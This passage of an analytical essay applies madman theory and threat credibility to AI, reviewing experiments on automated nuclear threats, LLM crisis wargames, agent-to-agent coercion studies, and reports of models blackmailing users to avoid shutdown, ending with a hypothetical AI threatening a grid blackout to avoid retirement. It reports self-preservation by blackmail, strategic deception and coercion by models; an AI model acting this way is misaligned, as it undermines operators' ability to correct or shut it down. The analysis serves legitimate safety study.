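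A threat can be less credible if the leader's own public dislikes the act, because an adversary may expect his advisers, his legislature or the next election to restrain him. In October 1969, Nixon worried about demonstrators, and North Vietnam's leaders could also read about the protests.

The same costs might also make a leader's apparent madness more believable. In Acharya and Grillo's model, a faint suspicion of madness gives a leader little advantage because sane leaders imitate mad ones. If voters punish leaders who seem unhinged, fewer sane leaders will pretend to be mad, and an adversary has more reason to think that anyone who persists is not acting. This would help a politician little, since the act becomes convincing only because it ruins his career. Schwartz's overall conclusion, that the costs may undermine the strategy, seems more likely to hold for a leader who has to win elections.

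*Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a talk McManus gave at the China Europe International Business School, describes a similar split between threats and promises. She reports that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but makes it harder for him to commit credibly to peace, especially if his reputation for madness is very strong. This matters because her newspaper study could only infer the two effects from who fought whom. McManus therefore accepts madman theory's central claim about credibility, even though her statistics are the main evidence against the theory.

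Campbell-Seremetis is more critical of the theory. He argues that leaders who seem irrational are more likely to face threats and force, and that they get worse results in negotiations. He tested this with surveys about a hypothetical crisis and about the real nuclear dispute between the United States and North Korea. Respondents said what they wanted their own government to do, so the surveys measure public support for a policy. He also examined the Korean War, in which American officials saw Communist China as irrational and the Soviet Union as reasonable, and treated the two quite differently. Comparing two adversaries in one war holds many factors constant, but China had an army fighting the Americans and the Soviet Union officially did not.

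Ausderan's working paper *Confronting the Crazy Dictator* (2017) also concerns the public, and examines how people's ideology and worldview affect their attitudes to irrational foreign leaders, including their support for using force. A leader who acts mad cannot choose who sees it, and the same behavior may make some citizens want to negotiate with him and others want to bomb him.

The strongest experimental evidence for unpredictability comes from ordinary negotiation, not international politics. Sinaceur and colleagues, in *The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (2013), ran three experiments on negotiators who switched between emotions. In the first, pairs of people bargained face to face, and one of each pair either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. In the second, participants received messages from a simulated opponent, and in the third they read about a negotiator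 who alternated between anger and disappointment. In all three, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiators. The researchers attribute this to unpredictability making people feel less in control of what happens.

This effect of unpredictability is real, and it does not depend on anyone believing that the otherwise normal negotiator is mad. But seeming mad can backfire because the negotiator can return with another demand and his opponent can attack him. Neither can happen in a laboratory negotiation, which ends when the parties agree. Feeling a loss of control might also affect a government quite differently, since a government can respond by buying weapons.

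### Why the experiments look kinder than the statistics

The two kinds of study conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measure different things. In the earlier worked example, most people surveyed would say they believed the threatener who might do anything, but the target still tried to disable him. McManus's dispute data record decisions like the target's, while a survey question about credibility measures only whether people believe the threat.

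The reputations also differ in strength. Someone who reads a short description of an erratic leader probably forms a milder impression than a government that has dealt with Saddam for a decade. McManus found the clearest harm from strong reputations and benefit only from slight ones. If questionnaires mostly create slight reputations, their results should show some benefit, especially when the scenario gives respondents no chance to attack first.

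Surveys also measure the effect of seeming mad on only one audience. In a real dispute, the leader's allies, generals and voters react too, and McManus's figures include the effects of all these reactions on the threat.

Finally, an experiment usually covers one crisis, while a reputation follows a leader for years. At the average rate in McManus's data, a leader with ten plausible opponents would be the target of less than one dispute in ten years in power. At nearly six times that rate, he would face about four. For the reasons given above, his reputation probably doesn't cause all of that difference, but even half of it would mean one or two extra disputes. A leader who wins a concession in one crisis by seeming mad could easily lose more in those disputes than he gained.

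## Experiments on how people judge threats and choices made by machines

The experiments on perceived madness described human leaders, whom respondents could judge from their experience with other people. People have much less experience to draw on when judging a machine. If a computer threatened to do something that would ruin both itself and them, they might think it mad, coldly rational, or certain to follow its program, and each belief calls for a different response.

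### Mad, rational or programmed

| If people think the machine is | Will it carry out the threat if they refuse? | Will it stop if they obey? | They should |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational and keen to survive | No | Perhaps | refuse |
| bound by its program | Yes, if the program says so | Yes, if the program says so | comply |
| mad or faulty | Quite possibly | Not reliably | disable it if they can |

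The two middle columns show p and q from the earlier inequality, the chances of harm after refusing and after complying. A machine's rationality alone doesn't determine whether its threat is credible, because a rational machine might not mind being destroyed. It would then resemble Ellsberg's blackmailer with abnormal payoffs, and people would have good reason to believe its threat.

A faulty machine belongs with a mad one because a malfunction can hurt people who have done everything it demanded.

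### Nuclear threats with no human in the loop

The experiments that come closest to a machine's threat are about nuclear weapons. Schwartz, who also ran the five madman experiments, conducted them with Horowitz (*Delegating Destruction*, 2026). The researchers asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Britain is committed to defending Estonia because both belong to NATO. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

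In one version, humans keep control of the weapons. In the other, Putin announces that Russia's artificial intelligence will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

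| Sample | Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | Chance that Russia uses one by mistake if NATO does not | Support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | 13 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Higher | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |

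The 2023 version told respondents outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later versions because a real system might include an override. They showed each MP both threats, in random order, to get more information from a small sample.

In 2023, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42 and 47 percent, so a large share of the public was prepared to defy an automated nuclear threat. Among the MPs, a 9-point difference is about ten people.

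In *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, respondents read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons before they read either nuclear threat. MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 34 percent after the vague warning and about 39 percent after either explicit threat. So MPs found the threat somewhat more credible when Putin made it explicit, but automating it added almost nothing.

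### Why automation made people more willing to yield

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation makes a threat more credible and that targets therefore back down, but their figures don't fit this argument neatly. The chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line is p, and the chance of an accidental strike if it does not is a large part of q. In the 2023 sample, respondents' estimates of these two chances rose by about the same amount, so the gap between them hardly changed. The earlier inequality implies that complying should have looked no more attractive than before, yet respondents became less willing to cross the line. MPs also became less willing, although neither of their estimates clearly changed.

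Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then switches the system off, but the scenario includes no guarantee of this.

They offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can reason with a computer as they might with Putin, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from something unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but the second has little to do with how dangerous the threat is.

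People also expect machines to malfunction outside this scenario. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts from around the world, most of whom thought that technologies such as AI make accidental nuclear escalation more likely. They also cite a study that found Americans regard autonomous weapons as fairly prone to accidents. A target that thinks this way will doubt a machine's assurance even if it believes the machine has no hostile aims.

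### How a tripwire differs from a madman

An automated launcher works by removing the leader's chance to back down, which is irrevocable commitment, the first of Ellsberg's techniques. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". The leader who owns the computer can be sane, and a sane leader has more use for such a device than a madman, whose threats people already believe.

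The two methods also affect assurance differently. An unpredictable leader is frightening because nobody knows what will set him off, so the target can't be sure how to stay safe. The threat from an automated system depends on everyone knowing its trigger. If the program launches only when it detects missiles or strike aircraft, the target knows what to avoid and, barring malfunctions, is safe as long as it does so.

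Automation still leaves some doubt. People have to build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it, so the target has to judge whether a sane leader would do that. Even Dead Hand, the Soviet Union's Cold War system, left the launch decision to a human. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. In the experiments, intelligence agencies vouched for the Russian system, but a real target might have only the leader's word.

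The computer in these experiments also makes no demand of its own. Putin is the one who wants Estonia, and Russia would suffer the retaliation. The results therefore apply most directly to something like the automatic script in the power-grid example. They apply less to an AI that decides as it goes along, because an AI that can plan and argue may also seem able to change its mind.

### Guessing what a language model will do

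Games against language models, the systems behind chatbots, give some idea of what people expect from them. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50, so a thoughtful player would guess about 33. But if the others reason the same way, the player should guess about 22, and so on down to zero. A low guess suggests that a player expects the others to reason many steps ahead.

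The students played first against one another and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share choosing zero rose from 4 percent to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

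In fact both models had chosen 50, so they had done neither. The students who chose zero still won, because any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50.

The difference in average guesses is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone faced the models after playing against people, so some students may have guessed lower because they had more time to think about the game. In one of the four sessions, students played the matching game against people in the first round. Without that session, the gap shrinks to about 4 points and could be due to chance. The rise in zeros is somewhat more robust, but it comes from only a few students. Both models were also early versions, far weaker than today's, and opinions of them may have changed since 2024.

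If people do expect a machine to calculate coldly, its threats to do things that would also harm itself should fail for the reason Ellsberg gave. Expecting the machine to cooperate would help people trust its assurances, but would do little to make its threats more frightening.

### Trusting a machine to keep its side

Whether people would believe a machine's assurance depends partly on how much they trust it, and a trust game can measure that trust. One player decides whether to give money to a partner, who can then return some of it or keep it all.

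In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran five games online with 2,905 participants, including a trust game. In some rounds ChatGPT decided for the partner, who still received the money. Participants trusted a human 74 percent of the time and ChatGPT 62 percent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do, they cooperated 56 percent of the time with humans and 49 percent with ChatGPT.

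Participants also treated ChatGPT worse when a random draw had put it in charge, so annoyance with partners who had handed over their decisions does not fully explain the effect. When participants could not tell whether they were facing a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did with people, which suggests that the effect comes from knowing that the partner is a machine.

Participants who found the AI's decisions harder to predict treated it less favourably, in ways that cost the players money. This is only a correlation, and such people may simply dislike AI, but it fits the idea that people find it hard to trust an agent whose aims they can't see. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants rated AI at 2.08 out of 4 for trustworthiness and cooperation, and humans at 2.25. This small gap suggests mild suspicion of ChatGPT, much weaker than the alarm that Saddam or Qaddafi caused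 in Washington.

*The art of compensation* (2024) describes a review of more than 90 studies with computer players, which concluded that people play more selfishly against machines and try to exploit them. If people try to exploit a machine, they presumably aren't very afraid of it.

The reaction varies by country, though. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States and found that people in Japan cooperated with AI as much as with humans, while Americans cooperated with it less. The reaction also depends on how the machine behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), participants exchanged messages with partners they knew to be machines. They cooperated as much with fair machines as with people, but less with machines that were selfish or always cooperated. An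 AI might therefore earn some trust in its assurances, as a state can by showing restraint toward targets that comply, but this would be harder for an AI that had just issued a ruinous threat.

### Playing chicken with a computer

In the games described so far, the worst a partner can do is keep the money or refuse to cooperate. Chicken comes closer to a self-harming threat, because a player who refuses to swerve risks a crash that hurts both players. For *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) had 20 students play 150 rounds of Chicken against a computer program, but told half of them that their opponent was the experimenter in the next room.

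A player who swerved while the other drove on lost 300 points, and the other gained 300. If neither swerved, each lost 1,000. In a single round, swerving gives a higher expected score if the chance that the opponent will drive on is above 30 percent. This threshold is Ellsberg's critical risk for the game.

The program was set to take turns at winning for 50 rounds, drive on persistently for the next 50, and then go back to taking turns. Students who thought they were playing a person were more sensitive to how fairly the program behaved. Only 18 students' data were usable, so the experiment can show little more than that the question merits a larger study. If the finding is right, people may respond to a computer's aggression more as a hazard than as an insult, and swerve when the odds favor it.

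The students also had no reason to think that losing a point in a crash would harm the program, so the experiment did not test how they would judge a machine with something to lose.

### Unfair offers from a computer

Resentment is one reason people resist a demand even when giving in would leave them better off, and the ultimatum game measures it. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if he rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who turns down 2 out of 10 harms himself slightly to punish the proposer, and people do this quite often.

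Here are the results of four studies that compared human and computer offers.

| Study | What responders did |
|---|---|
| *Money talks* (2014) | Rejected 34 percent of offers from people and 18 percent from computers, counting fair and unfair offers together |
| *There's Something about a Fair Split* (2012) | Rejected 33.2 percent of unfair offers that a human proposer had chosen and 30.5 percent that a computer had chosen for the proposer |
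| *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* (2012) | Tended to reject more offers from people, but whether this was specific to unfair offers depended on the statistical method |
| *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013) | Accepted 52 percent of offers from people and 53 percent from computers |

Overall, people seem somewhat more willing to accept a bad deal from a computer than from a person, but the difference ranges from large to none. Dvorak and colleagues found a very slight difference in the other direction, with participants demanding an average minimum of 4.17 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person.

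The results may vary because people resent greed, and a computer that gains nothing can't be greedy. When a human proposer keeps the money, as in Dvorak's experiment, people have somebody to resent even if a machine picked the numbers. An AI that demanded something for itself might be more like a greedy person than a neutral computer.

If people do feel less insulted by a machine, visibly backing down to one may be less humiliating than backing down to a rival, so a threatened target may find it easier to give in. This fits one explanation Schwartz and Horowitz suggest for the MPs' responses, that an automated threat gave them a better excuse.

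The ultimatum game can't show whether people would believe a machine's threat, because the rules guarantee that both players lose the money if the responder refuses. Like Sinaceur's negotiation experiments, the game also leaves out the risk of a second demand. Most people can turn down a few pounds out of pride more easily than they could accept the loss of a power grid.

### Switching off a robot that objects

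People who think a machine is dangerous can also turn it off, an option these games leave out. Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether people would turn off a machine that asked them not to. Their 85 participants each worked with Nao, a small humanoid robot, on a question-and-answer game and a schedule. The robot was chatty with some participants and businesslike with others. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the researchers told participants they were helping to improve the robot, then said over a loudspeaker that participants could switch it off if they wanted to.

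The robot objected to being switched off with some participants and stayed silent with others. Those who heard it object were more inclined to leave it on. ZME Science reports that six participants said they did not want to act against the robot's will, and three thought it had free will. One man said he would have felt guilty.

These participants were free to choose and lost nothing by leaving the robot on. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes an earlier study, run in 2007 by the human-robot interaction researcher Christoph Bartneck, in which a scientist made participants turn off a talking, cat-like robot while it begged for its life. All of them eventually did, though not easily. A robot's objection may therefore delay people rather than stop them, at least when someone in authority insists.

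The results complicate the contrast between the grid's operators and Conrad's police, whose scruples helped keep the chemist alive, because some people clearly have scruples about machines too. In the earlier model, these scruples would raise s, the cost of trying to disable the threatener, but they wouldn't by themselves make people obey. For the threatener who might do anything, disabling cost the target 25, refusing 40 and obeying 45. If scruples added more than 15 to the cost of disabling him, the target would leave him alone but still refuse his demand, because obeying would cost more than refusing.

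A robot's plea is also very different from an AI's threat. Nao was small and harmless, and its objection appealed to sympathy. A threat to black out a region would give people a strong reason to overcome their guilt, and software on a distant server has no face to make them feel guilty. But operators who have worked with a helpful system for years might be more attached to it than Horstmann's participants were to a robot they had just met.

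### An experiment that would test the threat itself

None of these experiments exposes people to a live threat from an AI that would damage itself by carrying out the threat. To run such an experiment, researchers would first have to convince participants that the AI had something to lose. They might use an assistant that had built up a memory over several sessions and visibly tried to preserve it.

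The assistant could then threaten to erase its own memory and the participant's earnings unless the participant handed over part of the earnings. The participant could refuse, pay or try to disconnect the assistant, with a stated chance that disconnecting would fail and trigger the loss. Researchers could describe the same assistant to different groups as a rational planner, a fixed script or a system that nobody understands. They could also ask each participant how likely the loss was after refusing and after paying, to estimate p and q directly.

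The assistant would also need to be able to make another demand after the participant paid. Otherwise paying would end the exchange, as accepting an offer does in the ultimatum game, and participants would have little reason to disconnect the assistant.

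## Simulations in which AI models make and receive threats

Researchers have run simulations in which AI models threaten one another, which are easier to arrange than experiments in which an AI threatens a person. Because the targets are also models, these simulations can't show how people would respond, but they can show what kinds of threats models make, whether those threats look mad, and how models respond to them.

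### A nuclear crisis between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One country, Alpha, has better weapons and a cautious president. The other, Beta, has a bigger army and a premier who likes risk. The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

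In each turn a model first assesses the situation, including how credible its opponent has been, and then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally it publicly signals what it intends to do, often with a conditional threat, and separately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides act at the same time, and each then sees what the other signalled and did.

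Separating the signal from the action makes bluffing measurable. It also gives each model a record of its opponent's last five turns for judging that opponent.

### Frequent threats and consistent ones

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, we will do Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent) and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 208.

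| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional threats | 241 | 34 | 10 |
| Threats followed by de-escalation | 27% | 29% | – |
| Actions that matched the signal | 75.3% | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Actions that went further than the signal | 9.9% | 17.8% | 24.2% |
| Actions that fell short of the signal | 14.8% | 10.5% | 25.8% |
| Opponents' ratings of its resolve as highly credible | 51% | 46% | 26% |
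| Games won and lost against other models | 6–6 | 8–4 | 4–8 |

GPT-5.2 made about six threats for every seven turns, while Claude made fewer than one for every five. Their threats worked about equally often. Claude made only 34 threats, so the gap of two percentage points between their success rates amounts to less than one threat.

Payne thinks that GPT-5.2 made its threats less credible by failing to act on them, and that Claude gained credibility by escalating after its warnings. The models' private assessments partly support this. In one game, Claude described GPT-5.2 as a systematic bluffer. But opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve more highly than any other model's. Payne attributes this to their trust that it would show restraint. That is the opposite of believing its threats, so the ratings are a poor measure of the kind of credibility that matters for madman theory.

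Claude did what it said it would while the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually did more than it had announced. The exception was its gravest threat, an all-out nuclear attack, which it made in 64 percent of its games and never carried out.

Comparing games with and without a deadline gives better evidence that actions build credibility. GPT-5.2 acted mildly in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it escalated far more and won six of eight games, and opponents rated its resolve highly credible 67 percent of the time, up from 43 percent. Claude's rating barely changed. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

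The 27 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The nearest comparison is with nuclear-level actions, which range from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to using them. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of those, so putting a threat into words may have added almost nothing. The figure also resembles Pauly's success rates for American threats, but that is probably a coincidence, because "de-escalation" here only means choosing a less aggressive action, such as a tank assault after a nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

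The rules probably explain much of this stubbornness. The side that acts more aggressively gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Players also read in several of the briefs that backing down will bring defections or national decline. In terms of the earlier inequality, a player lost a lot by giving in, and nothing stopped the threatener from pressing on afterwards. A sensible player therefore had good reason to refuse even if it believed the threat.

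### Unpredictability on purpose

Gemini, which Payne calls "The Madman", wrote about its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait," Gemini wrote in one game.

Some of this came from the prompt. The brief for Beta's premier describes him as known for unpredictable behaviour that keeps adversaries guessing, and Alpha's intelligence report calls him erratic. A model that talks about being unpredictable while playing him is following its assigned role. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style in each, which is a fair answer about style in general. But the 29 percent figure is not broken down by role, so it doesn't show how much Gemini would have talked this way without the prompt.

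The more telling remarks come from models playing Alpha, whose president is supposed to be cautious. The game sometimes simulates an accident by raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move learns that it was an accident. After one such accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more risk-prone than it was, and that it would use this "madman" perception to secure its gains. GPT-5.2 also noticed a "madman" window of opportunity after an accident, though it scored zero on Payne's count. Nobody had scripted these ideas for Alpha, although the strategic literature in the models' training data surely included them.

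In Acharya and Grillo's terms, these are sane types planning to pretend to be crazy. It isn't clear that the plan helped. Gemini lost twice as many games as it won, and opponents rated its signals "not credible" 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 percent for the other two models. But Gemini issued only ten conditional threats, far too few to tell whether looking mad made them more effective.

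The accidents also gave models a chance to reassure their opponents. The prompt invited them to consider telling the opponent that the escalation had been unintended, but none did so in any of the 46 turns with accidents. An opponent might not have believed such a message, but the models had little to lose by sending one, and without it opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression.

A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, when Gemini attacked GPT-5.2 to prevent a strike it expected. GPT-5.2 had signalled a final nuclear warning for three turns in a row while its actual use of nuclear weapons grew step by step. Gemini took the warnings as cover for an attack in preparation and launched on the fourth turn. However, the scenario had practically recommended striking first, since it stated that the enemy was preparing a first strike and that whoever struck first would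 probably survive.

### A launch that could win the game

One of Gemini's threats sounds much like Ellsberg's mad blackmailer. It said Beta would attack Alpha's cities unless Alpha stopped all its operations: "we either win together or perish together." Gemini made this threat on turn 15, the last turn the game allowed. According to Payne's description of the turn order, an opponent sees a signal only on the following turn, so GPT-5.2 probably never had a chance to respond.

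Treating the game as a test of madman theory has a more basic problem, which is that an all-out attack doesn't ruin the side that launches it unless both sides launch one on the same turn. Otherwise the attacker gains territory and can win outright. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini this way twice, after accidents turned its tactical strikes in one game and its final warning in the other into all-out attacks. In one of those games, Gemini had dismissed the danger, writing that "a clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing."

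Carrying out most of the nuclear threats in the tournament would therefore have harmed the country making them only within the story. Under the rules, a rational player might carry them out, so Ellsberg's puzzle doesn't arise. The model playing the leader also loses nothing if its fictional country is destroyed.

### A reviewer under pressure

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied coercion in office settings, where the target has to give reasons for its decision. In three of these settings, one AI agent asks another to approve something it should reject: a software feature that breaks European data protection law, code with a security flaw, or a research report with faulty methodology. The reviewing agent has a written policy to apply.

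The researchers told the first agent to coerce the reviewer and gave it ways to do so, such as filing a complaint about the reviewer's performance or reporting a named human colleague to the personnel department. The reviewer saw an alert when the agent took such an action, so it had good reason to believe further threats.

When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 percent of the time and said it had no bearing on their assessment 77 percent of the time. They did this even when refusing put the human colleague at risk. In 13 percent of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

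A model's account of its reasons may not be accurate, so approval rates are a better test.

| What the researchers told the first agent to do | Rise in approvals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 |
| Persuade | 18.9 |
| Coerce | 5.7 |

Coercion made no detectable difference in the data protection setting. The overall figure of 5.7 is low partly because some agents refused to coerce, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 95 percent of the time. Among agents that tried, approvals rose by about 15 points. Smith and colleagues think this overstates the effect, and one of their corrections lowers it to about 6. Both estimates are also inflated because agents told to coerce could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the first decision.

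As in the nuclear game, models that threatened more often didn't succeed more often. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, yet each got approval 18 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and got approval less often, in 13 and 12 percent of runs.

Reviewers approved 943 requests after a threat, but nearly all of these approvals came in the reviewer's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. Of 71 sentences in the approval messages that mentioned the threats or their consequences, none gave them as a reason to approve. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewer, or that they gave it a way to yield without losing face. The second explanation comes from research on people and states, which have reputations to protect.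 The first seems more likely for a reviewer in a short simulated exchange.

Threats had more effect in a fourth setting, in which two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The coercing agent got its preferred slot in 53.5 percent of runs. But 44.7 percent of runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides, though a shorter limit on the conversation may have raised that figure. Many of the failures came when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise while the other agent held out for more. The bargainer who would fight over anything less than 8 out of 10 has the same problem.

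### Blackmail with an obvious purpose

The office agents threatened others because researchers had told them to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the previous year in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The blackmail is closer to the power-grid example, because the AI makes the threat to keep itself running.

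The user in such a scenario would hardly need to think the AI mad to believe its threat, since the threat is a means of persuading the user not to shut it down. Unlike cutting off one's own electricity, revealing a damaging secret need not harm the blackmailer much, particularly one that already faces shutdown, so the threat can be credible without any appearance of irrationality. The weak point is assurance, because a user who gives in leaves the AI running with the secret still available to it.

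Anthropic blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* (2026). If that is right, the models were reproducing a familiar villain, which may be frightening but has motives that people can easily understand. That makes this blackmail a poor example of an inscrutable threat.

Heise online reports Anthropic's claim that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Anthropic was testing its own models, and training on similar tests can produce a good score without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial dilemmas of this kind, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models in situations very different from those dilemmas.

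### How much the set-up decides

League and Dawson (2026) ran another crisis game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, putting AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. Payne's results had led them to expect escalation, but the players avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

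*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. But all nine models in the study take part when the same decision is presented as a move in an academic game. Their willingness to threaten or launch in a game is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they thought the weapons were real.

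*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines from such experiments, including talk of "bloodthirsty" AI. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that simulations are better at mapping possible paths of escalation than at predicting outcomes. That seems about right for the madman remarks, which show that a model can think of exploiting a reputation for madness. We can't tell from 21 games how often one would.

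Simulated targets may also be bad at judging whether an opponent is unstable, which madman theory depends on them to do. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and failed to capture meaningful differences between opponents. Such a target might treat an unstable leader much like a steady one. The models in Payne's game did better, since they described one another in quite different terms, but they often failed to turn those descriptions into good predictions.

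A developer can specify in a model's instructions how it should respond to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model never to give in to threats that are silly or not credible, and always to give in to highly effective ones. In one example of a threat to ignore, a protester says he will stop watering his houseplants unless a manufacturer stops making a product. The manufacturer may well believe him, but it has no reason to care, because all the harm falls on the protester.

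The reviewers in the office experiments also had instructions. Their policy specified the grounds for approval, and a threat was not one of them, so they were doing their job when they disregarded it. Their only options were to approve or reject. The operators of a threatened power grid would have no such policy, would bear the damage themselves, and might be able to disconnect the machine.

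## Whether people would give in to an inscrutable AI or shut it down

In the power-grid example, an AI threatens to black out a region if its operators begin to retire it, although its own computers would stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel. The operators can refuse and retire it on schedule, which gives it time to act. They can also comply and leave it running, or try to disconnect it at once, before it can cause a blackout. No experiment has put people in this position, so the case for each choice rests mostly on argument. There is some evidence from 2026, when two AI developers had to decide what to do about systems that had broken into other organisations' computers.

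### Why the operators might believe the threat

Operators who cannot see an AI's aims cannot rule out that it has a strange goal that a blackout would serve, that it does not care whether it survives, or that it is faulty. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully remove this uncertainty, because nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that a person who could predict every decision such a system made could make the same decisions. That person would then be just as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human.

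This argument assumes too quickly that anyone who can predict a decision could also have made it. Someone could predict a system's decisions by running a copy and watching what it did, without becoming any smarter. The proof also covers only systems smarter than every human, and an AI could black out a region without being that smart. *On Controllability of AI* concedes that better-than-random prediction may be possible, and the operators need little more than that because they are deciding on rough odds.

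A bigger limitation is that Yampolskiy's argument is about how an AI might achieve its goals, whereas the credibility of a threat depends on what those goals are. The AI has already said what it will do, and the operators are wondering whether it wants to do it. Yampolskiy gives them reason to think they cannot foresee every way a very capable system might survive an attempt to switch it off. That bears more on the chance that a shutdown would fail than on the chance that the threat is real.

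Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, addresses the operators' problem more directly in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He points out that developers do not write an AI's plans. The plans emerge from training that rewards whatever works, so people have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. An AI may also behave fairly predictably in tests and then do something surprising in a new setting, and holding a power grid to ransom would surely be one. Goldstein adds that both sides in a conflict have reason to bluff, and that bluffs may have an unusually large effect when people know little about what an AI can do.

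Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally and never mentions madman theory, and Yampolskiy's result concerns prediction in general. The claim that inscrutability could make an AI's self-harming threat credible is therefore an original inference from their arguments. Its weak point is that the AI is demanding to be kept running, so it can hardly be indifferent to whether it runs. Goldstein notes that an AI might resist an off-switch whatever its goal, because it cannot pursue that goal once turned off, and it would have the same reason not to cut its own power.

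Ellsberg's sensible threatener accepts a refusal when punishing it would hurt him more than the refusal did. An AI that faces certain retirement, however, loses everything when the operators refuse, so causing a blackout would leave it almost no worse off. It would gain nothing either, but a slight desire for revenge or a habit of doing what it has announced could be enough to make it act. The operators therefore have some reason to believe the threat even if they think the AI is sane and wants to survive.

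### Why they might not trust its promise

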